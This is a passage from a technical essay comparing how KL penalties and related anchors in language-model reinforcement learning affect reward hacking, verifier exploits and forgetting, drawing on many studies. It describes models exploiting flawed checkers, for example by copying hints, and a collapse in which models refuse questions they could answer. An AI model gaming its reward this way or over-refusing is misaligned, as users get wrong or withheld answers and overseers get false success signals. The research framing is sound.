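In practice they do not. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts. An eight-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and the proxies learned from its preferences. They reset the reference model every 200 steps and searched for a good β for each method separately. The table shows how often the true reward preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's own:

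| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a great deal on three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the resets. They also compared the two settings from the example above, a coefficient of 0.06 without resets and 0.3 with them. After 1,200 steps the two policies had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the policy trained with resets had a much higher true reward.

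Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference model and lowered the coefficient from β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third, and so on, which gives the same optimum as resetting the reference model every round. This did notably better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

A short calculation narrows down the reason. Suppose round k−1 reached its optimum. Substituting that policy into the objective for round k gives

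$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1})=k\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

The bracket on the right is the objective with the falling β, so the two objectives would differ only in scale, which optimizers such as Adam largely cancel. The advantage of resets must therefore come mostly from rounds that end short of the optimum, as real ones do. In those rounds, resets tie the policy at full strength to the model that training reached, while the falling schedule ties it more and more weakly to the original model. Ackermann and colleagues give this explanation and add that the model reached in the previous round lies in a region where the reward model is good.

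They expect the reward model to be good there because of flatness. If a slight change to a response changes its proxy score a lot, the score is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. Training that settles where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward should avoid such errors. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had leveled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell with it. The benefit thus depends on training past the point where the reward stops rising, so resets take a lot of compute. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and a policy could also settle in a flat region where the reward model is wrong.

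The advantage did not carry over reliably to more varied instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, Qwen models trained with resets had win rates of 17.4% at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% at 1.5 billion and 49.2% at 3 billion, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for those trained with a fixed reference model. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, which may have been too short for resets to help. With DPO, resets changed the summarization results by less than two points in either direction.

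Ackermann and colleagues got their best AlpacaFarm results (18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%) without a reference model. They penalized the size of the gradient instead, estimating the penalty's effect with a second pass at slightly shifted weights. This replaces a penalty on distance from the reference model with one on sharpness. They still had to tune the new penalty's strength on this dataset, as they did with β.

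### A different target for each domain

DeepSeek changed what the policy is held close to. Its previous model, V3.2, learned all its tasks in a single mixed stage, where different penalties suited different domains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that replaces this stage entirely. The developers first train a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, using example answers and then GRPO. A single student then learns from more than ten specialists by on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of prompt provides its own probabilities for every next token. With $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the prompts of domain $i$ and $\pi_{E_i}$ for its specialist, the student minimizes

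$$\sum_i w_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This objective contains no reward. It consists entirely of anchors, each tied to a different model.

The weights $w_i$ reflect the importance of each specialist, but they affect the result only when the shared parameters force a compromise between specialists. If the student can match every specialist on that specialist's own prompts, every term is zero whatever the weights. The weights also don't change the student's target. If a specialist solves a problem in 86% of attempts, the target is 86% at any weight. A β that varies by domain would work differently, because β determines where the optimum lies even for a policy that can represent any distribution.

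The choice of β has moved into the specialists' training, though. Suppose specialist $i$ reached the optimum for its reward $r_i$ with coefficient $\beta_i$, and all the specialists started from the same reference model. By the formula for the optimal policy,

$$w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})=-\frac{w_i}{\beta_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

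Distilling from these specialists would then amount to mixed reinforcement learning with a separate $\beta$ for each domain. Unlike in mixed reinforcement learning, designers can set each $\beta_i$ in its own run and check the result before it affects any other domain. They also don't need to convert poetry scores and test results to a common scale, because the student's loss measures every domain in nats. But if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the student learns the exploit too, and no separate reward discourages it.

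The DeepSeek developers say this method largely avoids the losses common in mixed reinforcement learning, but they report no comparison. Estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone was noisy and often made training unstable, so they compute it over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, they store each specialist's last internal layer and reconstruct the probabilities when needed.

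The GLM-5 developers also end training with on-policy distillation, to recover skills that the model lost during successive stages. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages. This version uses only the sampled token and replaces the usual advantage with $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi)$, so training favors tokens to which the teacher gives more probability than the student does. GLM-5 has no anchor during its reasoning stage, but the distillation at the end pulls the policy back toward earlier checkpoints.

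### Whether the recipes drop it for open-ended tasks

A defender of the anchor can reply that these recipes rely heavily on verifiable rewards, where the case for a penalty was already weak. Only one of the four clearly drops the penalty on open-ended tasks, and the evidence for that one is secondhand:

| Recipe | Tasks with automatic checks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | No penalty in the reasoning stage or the agent objective | Not stated |
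| Kimi K3 | No penalty, according to Lambert | No penalty, if Lambert's statement covers every stage |
| Tmax | No penalty | None in training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists' settings close to those of earlier models | The same, before distillation |

GLM-5's general stage covers writing, translation and role-playing. It combines rules with two kinds of reward model, one of which the developers describe as more open to exploitation, and it uses responses by human experts to keep the style from becoming formulaic. The developers don't mention a KL penalty for this stage, but they don't say they removed one either. DeepSeek's specialists probably kept a penalty in at least some domains, since the developers still mention reference models in describing the training system. Lambert says the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept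 one for stability.

Ackermann and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they changed the kind of reward and kept the task the same. They trained two Qwen models on grade-school mathematics. The reward for correctness came either from a rule-based check or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded the response. These are accuracies on test problems:

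| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm with the rule-based check and helped the smaller model, but it ruined the larger model with the judge. Since the problems were the same, this supports choosing the anchor by how reliable the reward is rather than by subject. The size of the differences is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues used a β of 0.05 without tuning it and ran the larger model only once per setting. The gradient penalty did best in every row, so the result also supports replacing the anchor, but not simply removing it.

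Automatic checks can need a lot of work before a developer can safely train on them without an anchor. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit their terminal tasks. It classified 76.4% of the checks as too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks leaked the answer. The researchers then used a model to repair the faulty tasks.

Another reply is that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty (β = 0), because the policy learns from its own samples. Lambert shows a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed steadily, while its KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Those who would drop the anchor can take this as a sign that it is redundant. But a successful run without a penalty doesn't show that moving far from the reference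 model is harmless, since the policy may never have moved far.

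## Does staying close prevent reward exploitation?

A policy that never moves away from the reference model can't exploit its reward or learn anything else. The case for a larger β on tasks with unreliable rewards therefore requires that an anchored policy have a higher true reward than an unanchored one at the same distance from the reference model. In the best-known experiment, it did not. Staying close does limit exploits that the reference model almost never produces, as long as the reward's errors are not too extreme.

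### The anchor as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the true reward. A penalty discourages changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy reward, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do. If the extra proxy reward had reflected real improvement, the true reward should have risen too. The penalized policies stopped moving away from the reference model sooner, at a true reward that the unpenalized policy also reached before moving further. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and warn that it may be sensitive to other training settings.

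Early stopping can still help a lot. In a similar experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy trained without a penalty ended with a true reward of 9.16, far below the reference model's 16.37. With the best KL penalty, it ended at 16.81. A developer who trains on one task could get much of this benefit by keeping the best checkpoint. In a mixed run, however, stopping to protect poetry also ends the training on mathematics. A larger β on poetry prompts effectively stops the training on poetry early while the training on mathematics continues, which is an advantage even if the anchor has no other benefit.

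Some methods do more than stop early. Ackermann and colleagues got a much higher true reward at a similar proxy reward by resetting the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested a range of β values on a one-billion-parameter summarizer. Anchoring kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration, and no anchored run matched the peak true reward of the paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable.

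DPO can also over-optimize, even though the policy has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted this curve with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Runs with weak anchors did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as they drifted further from the reference model.

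IPO was less prone to this decline and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. Its loss for a pair with margin $m$ is $(\beta m-1)^2$, which is lowest at a margin of 1/β. At β = 0.1, increasing the margin beyond 10 nats no longer lowers the IPO loss, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO.

Tightening the anchor may not prevent reward exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted the change in its log-probability, and found that length explained more of the change when the anchor was strong. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features of the preference data. Long answers are the classic exploit of preference training, so a tight budget may restrict useful changes more than it restricts the exploit. This is still a hypothesis,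 supported by a correlation within one dataset.

### How a tiny divergence can buy a huge proxy gain

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no amount of closeness to the reference model is enough to prevent reward exploitation when the reward error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Extreme errors are then rare, but a policy can still exploit them while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model small.

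Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the error exceeds $x$ on a share $1/x^3$ of the reference model's responses, for every $x$ above 1. Suppose also that a second policy produces responses with error above some high threshold $t$ a share $10/t$ of the time. Within the group of responses above the threshold, and within the group below it, relative frequencies are the same as in the reference model. The table compares this policy's gain with the largest gain possible if the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

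| Threshold | Reference model's share above it | Policy's share above it | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain from error | Largest gain if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.8 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.0 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | One in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15.0 | 0.06 |

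A higher threshold makes the exploit rarer and more extreme. The proxy gain stays at about 15, while the divergence falls toward zero. The true reward doesn't change, because the responses with huge errors are of average quality. Even at a β of 10, the penalty for the policy in the last row is only 0.024, compared with a proxy gain of 15. Raising β because a domain's reward is unreliable therefore gives no protection if the errors are of this kind. The formula for the optimal policy also doesn't define a valid policy here, because its normalizing term $Z(x)$ is infinite for every β.

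These policies are possible under the objective, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. In the informal argument for this, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits are extreme, making them less frequent greatly reduces the proxy reward, while lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces it very little. The policy would then use its KL budget on exploits and return to ordinary quality elsewhere. This is a reason not to rely on a fixed KL budget where heavy tails are plausible.

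Current reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would put the policy 13.35 nats from the reference model, yet this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

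A pass/fail reward can't be heavy-tailed, because it is bounded. Clipping a learned reward also bounds it, but can distort the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits are heavy-tailed and a clipped reward would leave the agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Errors that an anchor can handle

With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small proxy gain, but that alone doesn't make the anchor useful. Suppose the proxy is $r=g+z$, where $g$ is the true reward and $z$ is the error. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{g/\beta}e^{z/\beta}$. If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $g$, so the policy earns the same true reward as if it had been trained on $g$ with the same β, but with a larger KL divergence from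 the reference model. Weakening the anchor then always raises the true reward, so there is no exploitation to prevent.

An anchor prevents exploitation when the errors are light-tailed but depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence behind the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. A simple example produces the same pattern. Let true reward have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the proxy be exact for responses of above-average quality and have a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy looks unbiased. The optimal policies are:

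| β | KL divergence (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | +1.16 | +0.31 |
| 1 | 1.36 | +2.56 | +0.23 |
| 0.67 | 4.49 | +5.03 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 8.86 | +7.55 | −0.34 |

Moderate scores mostly go to good responses, but very high scores mostly go to poor responses that the reward model overrates by mistake. The policy stays better than the reference model when β is 1 or more, but not when it is 0.67. A domain whose reward model was equally accurate at every level of quality could use a much smaller β. Advocates of domain-specific coefficients are right about exploitation when domains differ in this way.

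### Distance without direction

Whether a limit on distance restrains an exploit also depends on how often the reference model already produces it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study checkers that pass every correct response and some incorrect ones. They show that the exploit rate of a policy K nats from the reference model differs from the reference model's rate by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For this bound to guarantee a rise of no more than 10 percentage points, K must be at most 0.02. In their analysis of training by exact gradient steps, K never exceeds the rise in the pass rate divided by β, so a policy whose pass rate rises from 20% to 100% would need a β of 40 for that guarantee.

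That bound is loose when exploits are rare. The exact limit comes from a policy that spends its whole budget on exploits:

| Exploits under the reference model | Highest rate within 0.1 nats | Within 1 nat | Within 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 69% | 100% |

A budget of 5 nats, less than the 6 to 10 that Ziegler and colleagues used, does not protect against an exploit with a starting rate of 1%. It gives some protection against an exploit with a starting rate of one in a million, and a smaller budget gives much more.

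With a pass/fail reward, the optimal policy raises the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor. As Li, Pandey and Chen point out in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), exploits therefore make up the same share of passing responses to that prompt as they do in the reference model, whatever the anchor strength β. A stronger anchor reduces the number of exploits only by reducing the number of correct answers in the same proportion.

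In practice, the share can get much worse during training instead of staying constant. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% were exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The reference model had already learned the exploit, so the table above predicts little protection on this kind of task.

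Moya and colleagues also prove that no remedy using only the checker's verdicts can be guaranteed to reduce exploits rather than correct answers. They compare two possible worlds in which the correct responses in one are the exploits in the other. The checker passes the same responses in both, so the training record is identical, and any correction that reduces exploits in one world reduces correct answers in the other. By the same reasoning, a rule that adjusts β according to pass rates or measured KL may work on a particular task, but it can't be guaranteed to work without information about correctness. In the digit experiment, true labels for a quarter of the passing responses were enough for a corrected version of GRPO to reach 95.2% correct.

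### When a stronger anchor lowers accuracy

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute the policy's whole distribution over them at every step. The checker for each problem accepted the correct answer and one wrong one, and the researchers varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

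The problems share weights, so training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less probable on the others, and training on one that accepts it makes it more probable. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced exploits from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, exploits averaged 16%, though this varied widely between runs. The contrast was much sharper with GRPO's sampled updates, where the exploit rate rose by 66 percentage points when every problem accepted the same wrong answer.

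An anchor works against both effects because it pulls the policy back toward the reference model's mixture of correct answers and exploits. Where sharing had suppressed the exploits, raising β to 0.3 removed the suppression entirely, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Exploits returned to 13% of answers, so accuracy could not have exceeded about 0.87 even if every answer had passed the checker. Restoring the exploits therefore caused roughly two-thirds of the loss, and answers that the checker still rejected caused the rest.

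The experiment is small, and Li and colleagues planted the exploits in the training data instead of waiting for the policy to discover them. But it shows that the reference model isn't automatically safer than the trained policy. An anchor helps when the reference model's accepted answers are better than those that training would produce, which a designer can't assume for every task.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found a similar limit in a realistic setting. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its score on the AIME 2024 competition peaked, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference model. Without a penalty, the score declined even though the training reward kept rising. Penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. Anchoring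 to the original base model instead made performance decline quickly.

The reward was a correct-answer check in both training and evaluation, so this decline was not reward exploitation in the usual sense. The policy learned patterns that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. Huang and colleagues blame the usual direction of the divergence, which lets the policy abandon many of the reference model's methods with little penalty. They found that the divergence averaged over the reference model's responses remained large even where the penalty had made the usual one small. Their alternative adds a correct response from the reference model to every group of samples, so that training keeps reinforcing methods the policy might otherwise drop. With this change, validation scores kept improving.

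### When the anchor's own gradient vanishes

The direction of the divergence matters even more when a model can refuse to answer. To discourage guessing, some developers award 1 for a correct answer, deduct λ for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. If λ is 4.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 82%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can lead a model to refuse nearly everything, rather than only the questions it doesn't know, and that the anchor does little to prevent this.

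Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where σ is the logistic function and $v$ is a score that training adjusts. The reference model's score is $v_0$. If answering earns $m$ on average, the gradient of the reward is $\sigma'(v)\,m$, and the gradient of the KL divergence is

$$\sigma'(v)\,(v-v_0).$$

Both contain $\sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which vanishes as the answer rate approaches zero. The further the policy drifts toward refusing, the weaker the pull back becomes.

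Suppose the reference model answers 88% of questions and 55% of its answers are right, so that answering loses 1.475 points on average. With β = 0.05, the opposing forces on $v$ are:

| Current answer rate | Reward's push toward refusing | Pull back, usual KL | Pull back, KL in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.369 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.133 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
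| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |

With the usual KL, the reward and the penalty balance only when the model answers about one question in a trillion. With the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the pull toward the reference model doesn't vanish, and the answer rate settles near 3%. That is still far too low, but it leaves the policy some answers to learn from. Tang and Munos found that GRPO's default penalty follows this opposite direction for a single token, so it might resist the collapse better. But it would need samples that contain an answer, and a small group will rarely include one once refusals dominate.

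The penalty is also too small to prevent total refusal. A policy that refuses everything is only log(1/0.12), or 2.1, nats from the reference model. In this example, it scores higher than the reference model on the training objective for any β below about 0.6, and Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range for β.

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, abstaining is one of the policy's actions, and the decision to answer depends on a limited signal that all the questions share. If each question had its own adjustable score, the model would learn the sensible rule. The proof doesn't fully cover ordinary transformers, but within ten updates a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve, and both gradients then measured zero. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model later recovered. The proposed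 remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to withhold low-confidence answers only afterward.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare responses

The heavy-tailed example works because the KL divergence charges so little for a large increase in a tiny probability. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

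If the policy makes a response 1,000 times more probable, that response contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average in the KL divergence and 1,000 to the one in χ². In the heavy-tailed table, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 in the first row to 0.0024 in the last, while χ² rises from about ten thousand to about ten million. A χ² penalty would therefore deter these exploits most strongly in the cases where the KL penalty is close to zero.

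Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that uses only one fact about the reward, its correlation κ with the true reward over the reference model's responses. Measure both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference model. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Maximizing the right-hand side means penalizing $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a coefficient of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. A designer can use this to set the strength for each domain by estimating the correlation κ from a sample of the reference model's responses with trusted scores. The coefficient is 0.14σ for a correlation of 0.99, 0.44σ for 0.9 and 0.87σ for 0.5. It never exceeds σ, so once the correlation is low, a less reliable reward hardly changes it.

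The guarantee is useful only near the reference model. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference has a χ² divergence of at least $e^K-1$. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.57 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain at 1 nat, which is feasible. At 10 nats, it must rise by about 65 standard deviations. Much reinforcement learning on language models ends up at such distances, where the theorem guarantees no improvement even if the policy has improved.

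In the chat experiment above, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the best χ² penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94 over five runs, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this difference is weak evidence that χ² is better. The χ² runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and χ² generally worked over a wider range of coefficients. If that holds elsewhere, designers would need to tune the strength less for each task. In a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) grants that the usual KL penalty "seems to work okay" for language models.

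Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalizing differences in the situations that the policy reaches as well as in its actions, because a small change in each action can add up to a very different outcome over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the best KL penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference model, at −73.4 against −72.6 (in thousands), while the χ² penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply but not for a model that uses tools over many turns, so an anchor tuned on chat may give false confidence for tool use.

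### Which tasks meet the conditions

A task-specific β helps against exploitation when the reference model rarely produces the exploit and the reward's errors are light-tailed. Judged by these conditions, common kinds of task differ a good deal:

| Task and reward | Are exploits rare under the reference model? | Are the errors light-tailed? | Would a larger β help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, exact answer check | Usually | Yes, the reward is bounded | There is little to prevent |
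| Code, supplied tests | Only if the tests are thorough | Yes, bounded | Only against rare exploits |
| Summaries and chat, reward model | Gibberish is rare, but padding is not | Apparently | Against gibberish more than padding |
| Questions with the option to abstain | No, refusals are ordinary | Yes, bounded | Very little at the usual strengths |
| Trading, profit as reward | Unknown | No | No |

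The case for a stronger anchor is thus strongest in chat and summarization with a learned reward, but even there the anchor prevents only some reward exploitation. A reward model may overrate both nonsense and long-winded answers. Nonsense is so improbable under the reference model that even a moderate limit on KL restrains it, while making an answer slightly longer adds almost no KL.

For tasks with checkers, whether the checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers matters more than the subject. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares several flawed checkers with an exact one and finds that those that tend to wrongly accept answers lead to exploitation. One of them lowered the true reward in every repeated run. If such a checker accepts the reference model's ordinary mistakes, exploits are not rare to begin with, and a larger β preserves those mistakes along with the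 correct answers.

Repairing the reward can prevent exploitation when the anchor can't. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a required format. A policy can satisfy these constraints while neglecting the rest of the request. The paper's method uses the reference model to calibrate the reward. With β at zero, it still improved constraint satisfaction over the starting model and largely preserved response quality.

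A designer can estimate how rare exploits are before training by sampling high-scoring responses from the reference model and having people grade them. If 3,000 such responses contain no exploit, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even from that rate, a policy could in principle reach about 22% while staying within 1 nat of the reference model, so the check supports a stronger anchor only if the budget is also small. The check can also miss exploits too rare to appear in a sample of this size, which are the kind a tight anchor restrains best.

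## Does drift on one task damage the others?

The argument for a single β assumes that a nat of KL divergence does equal harm on every task. All tasks share one set of weights, so training on one is likely to affect the others. In experiments so far, reinforcement learning has usually caused little such spillover, but the damage per nat varies enormously between tasks. A penalty on the training prompts is often a poor way to prevent that damage.

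### Distance on the new task as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty. Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and older abilities. With reinforcement learning, the older scores barely moved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

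To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a small network that they could train to convergence hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network on digit images explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and both training methods fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. The 0.96 that Lambert quotes in the lecture comes from this small network, and the same kind of fit explained 71% for the language models.

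This divergence averages over the original model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the policy's. In the small network, the usual penalty's direction explained 93%, so the difference matters little there.

Reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model because the policy learns from its own samples. With a pass/fail reward, each update raises the probability of correct responses that the policy already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, this process ends at the policy nearest to the starting model among those that always succeed. Suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over five equally good wordings. Doubling the probability of each wording makes the model always right, at a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Training on examples that always use the same wording can also make it always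 right, but at a distance of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of the proof, so it helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Two experiments support this explanation. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct samples behaved much like GRPO, while one that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the small network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels that required the least movement.

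Staying close to the reference model therefore seems to matter, but these results don't show that it requires a penalty. The reinforcement-learning runs on language models forgot little with no penalty (β = 0).

### Equal distances, unequal damage

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, with and without the penalty, to train Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including competition mathematics and safety. The balance of learning and forgetting was about the same with a β of 0.05 as with no penalty, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

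Training on arithmetic also did little harm to conversational ability. After GRPO on the arithmetic game, the 8B Llama's win rate in open-ended chat went from 41.6% to 42.0%, and the 7B Qwen's went from 36.5% to 34.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers to the same game cut both win rates to below 1%.

For their two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence on the training task, averaged over the starting model's responses. The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, so a negative loss is a gain.

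| Training task | Method | Llama 1B: KL (nats) | Llama 1B: loss | Qwen 1.5B: KL (nats) | Qwen 1.5B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Supervised | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge | Supervised | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Arithmetic game | Supervised | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
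| Arithmetic game | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

In supervised training on general knowledge, Qwen lost 4.7 points on other tasks per nat of divergence, more than 200 times the 0.02 points it lost per nat when trained on the arithmetic game. GRPO moved Llama 71 nats on arithmetic without any forgetting. Across all of these runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The law in *RL's Razor* may hold well for different ways of learning one task but fail when comparing different tasks.

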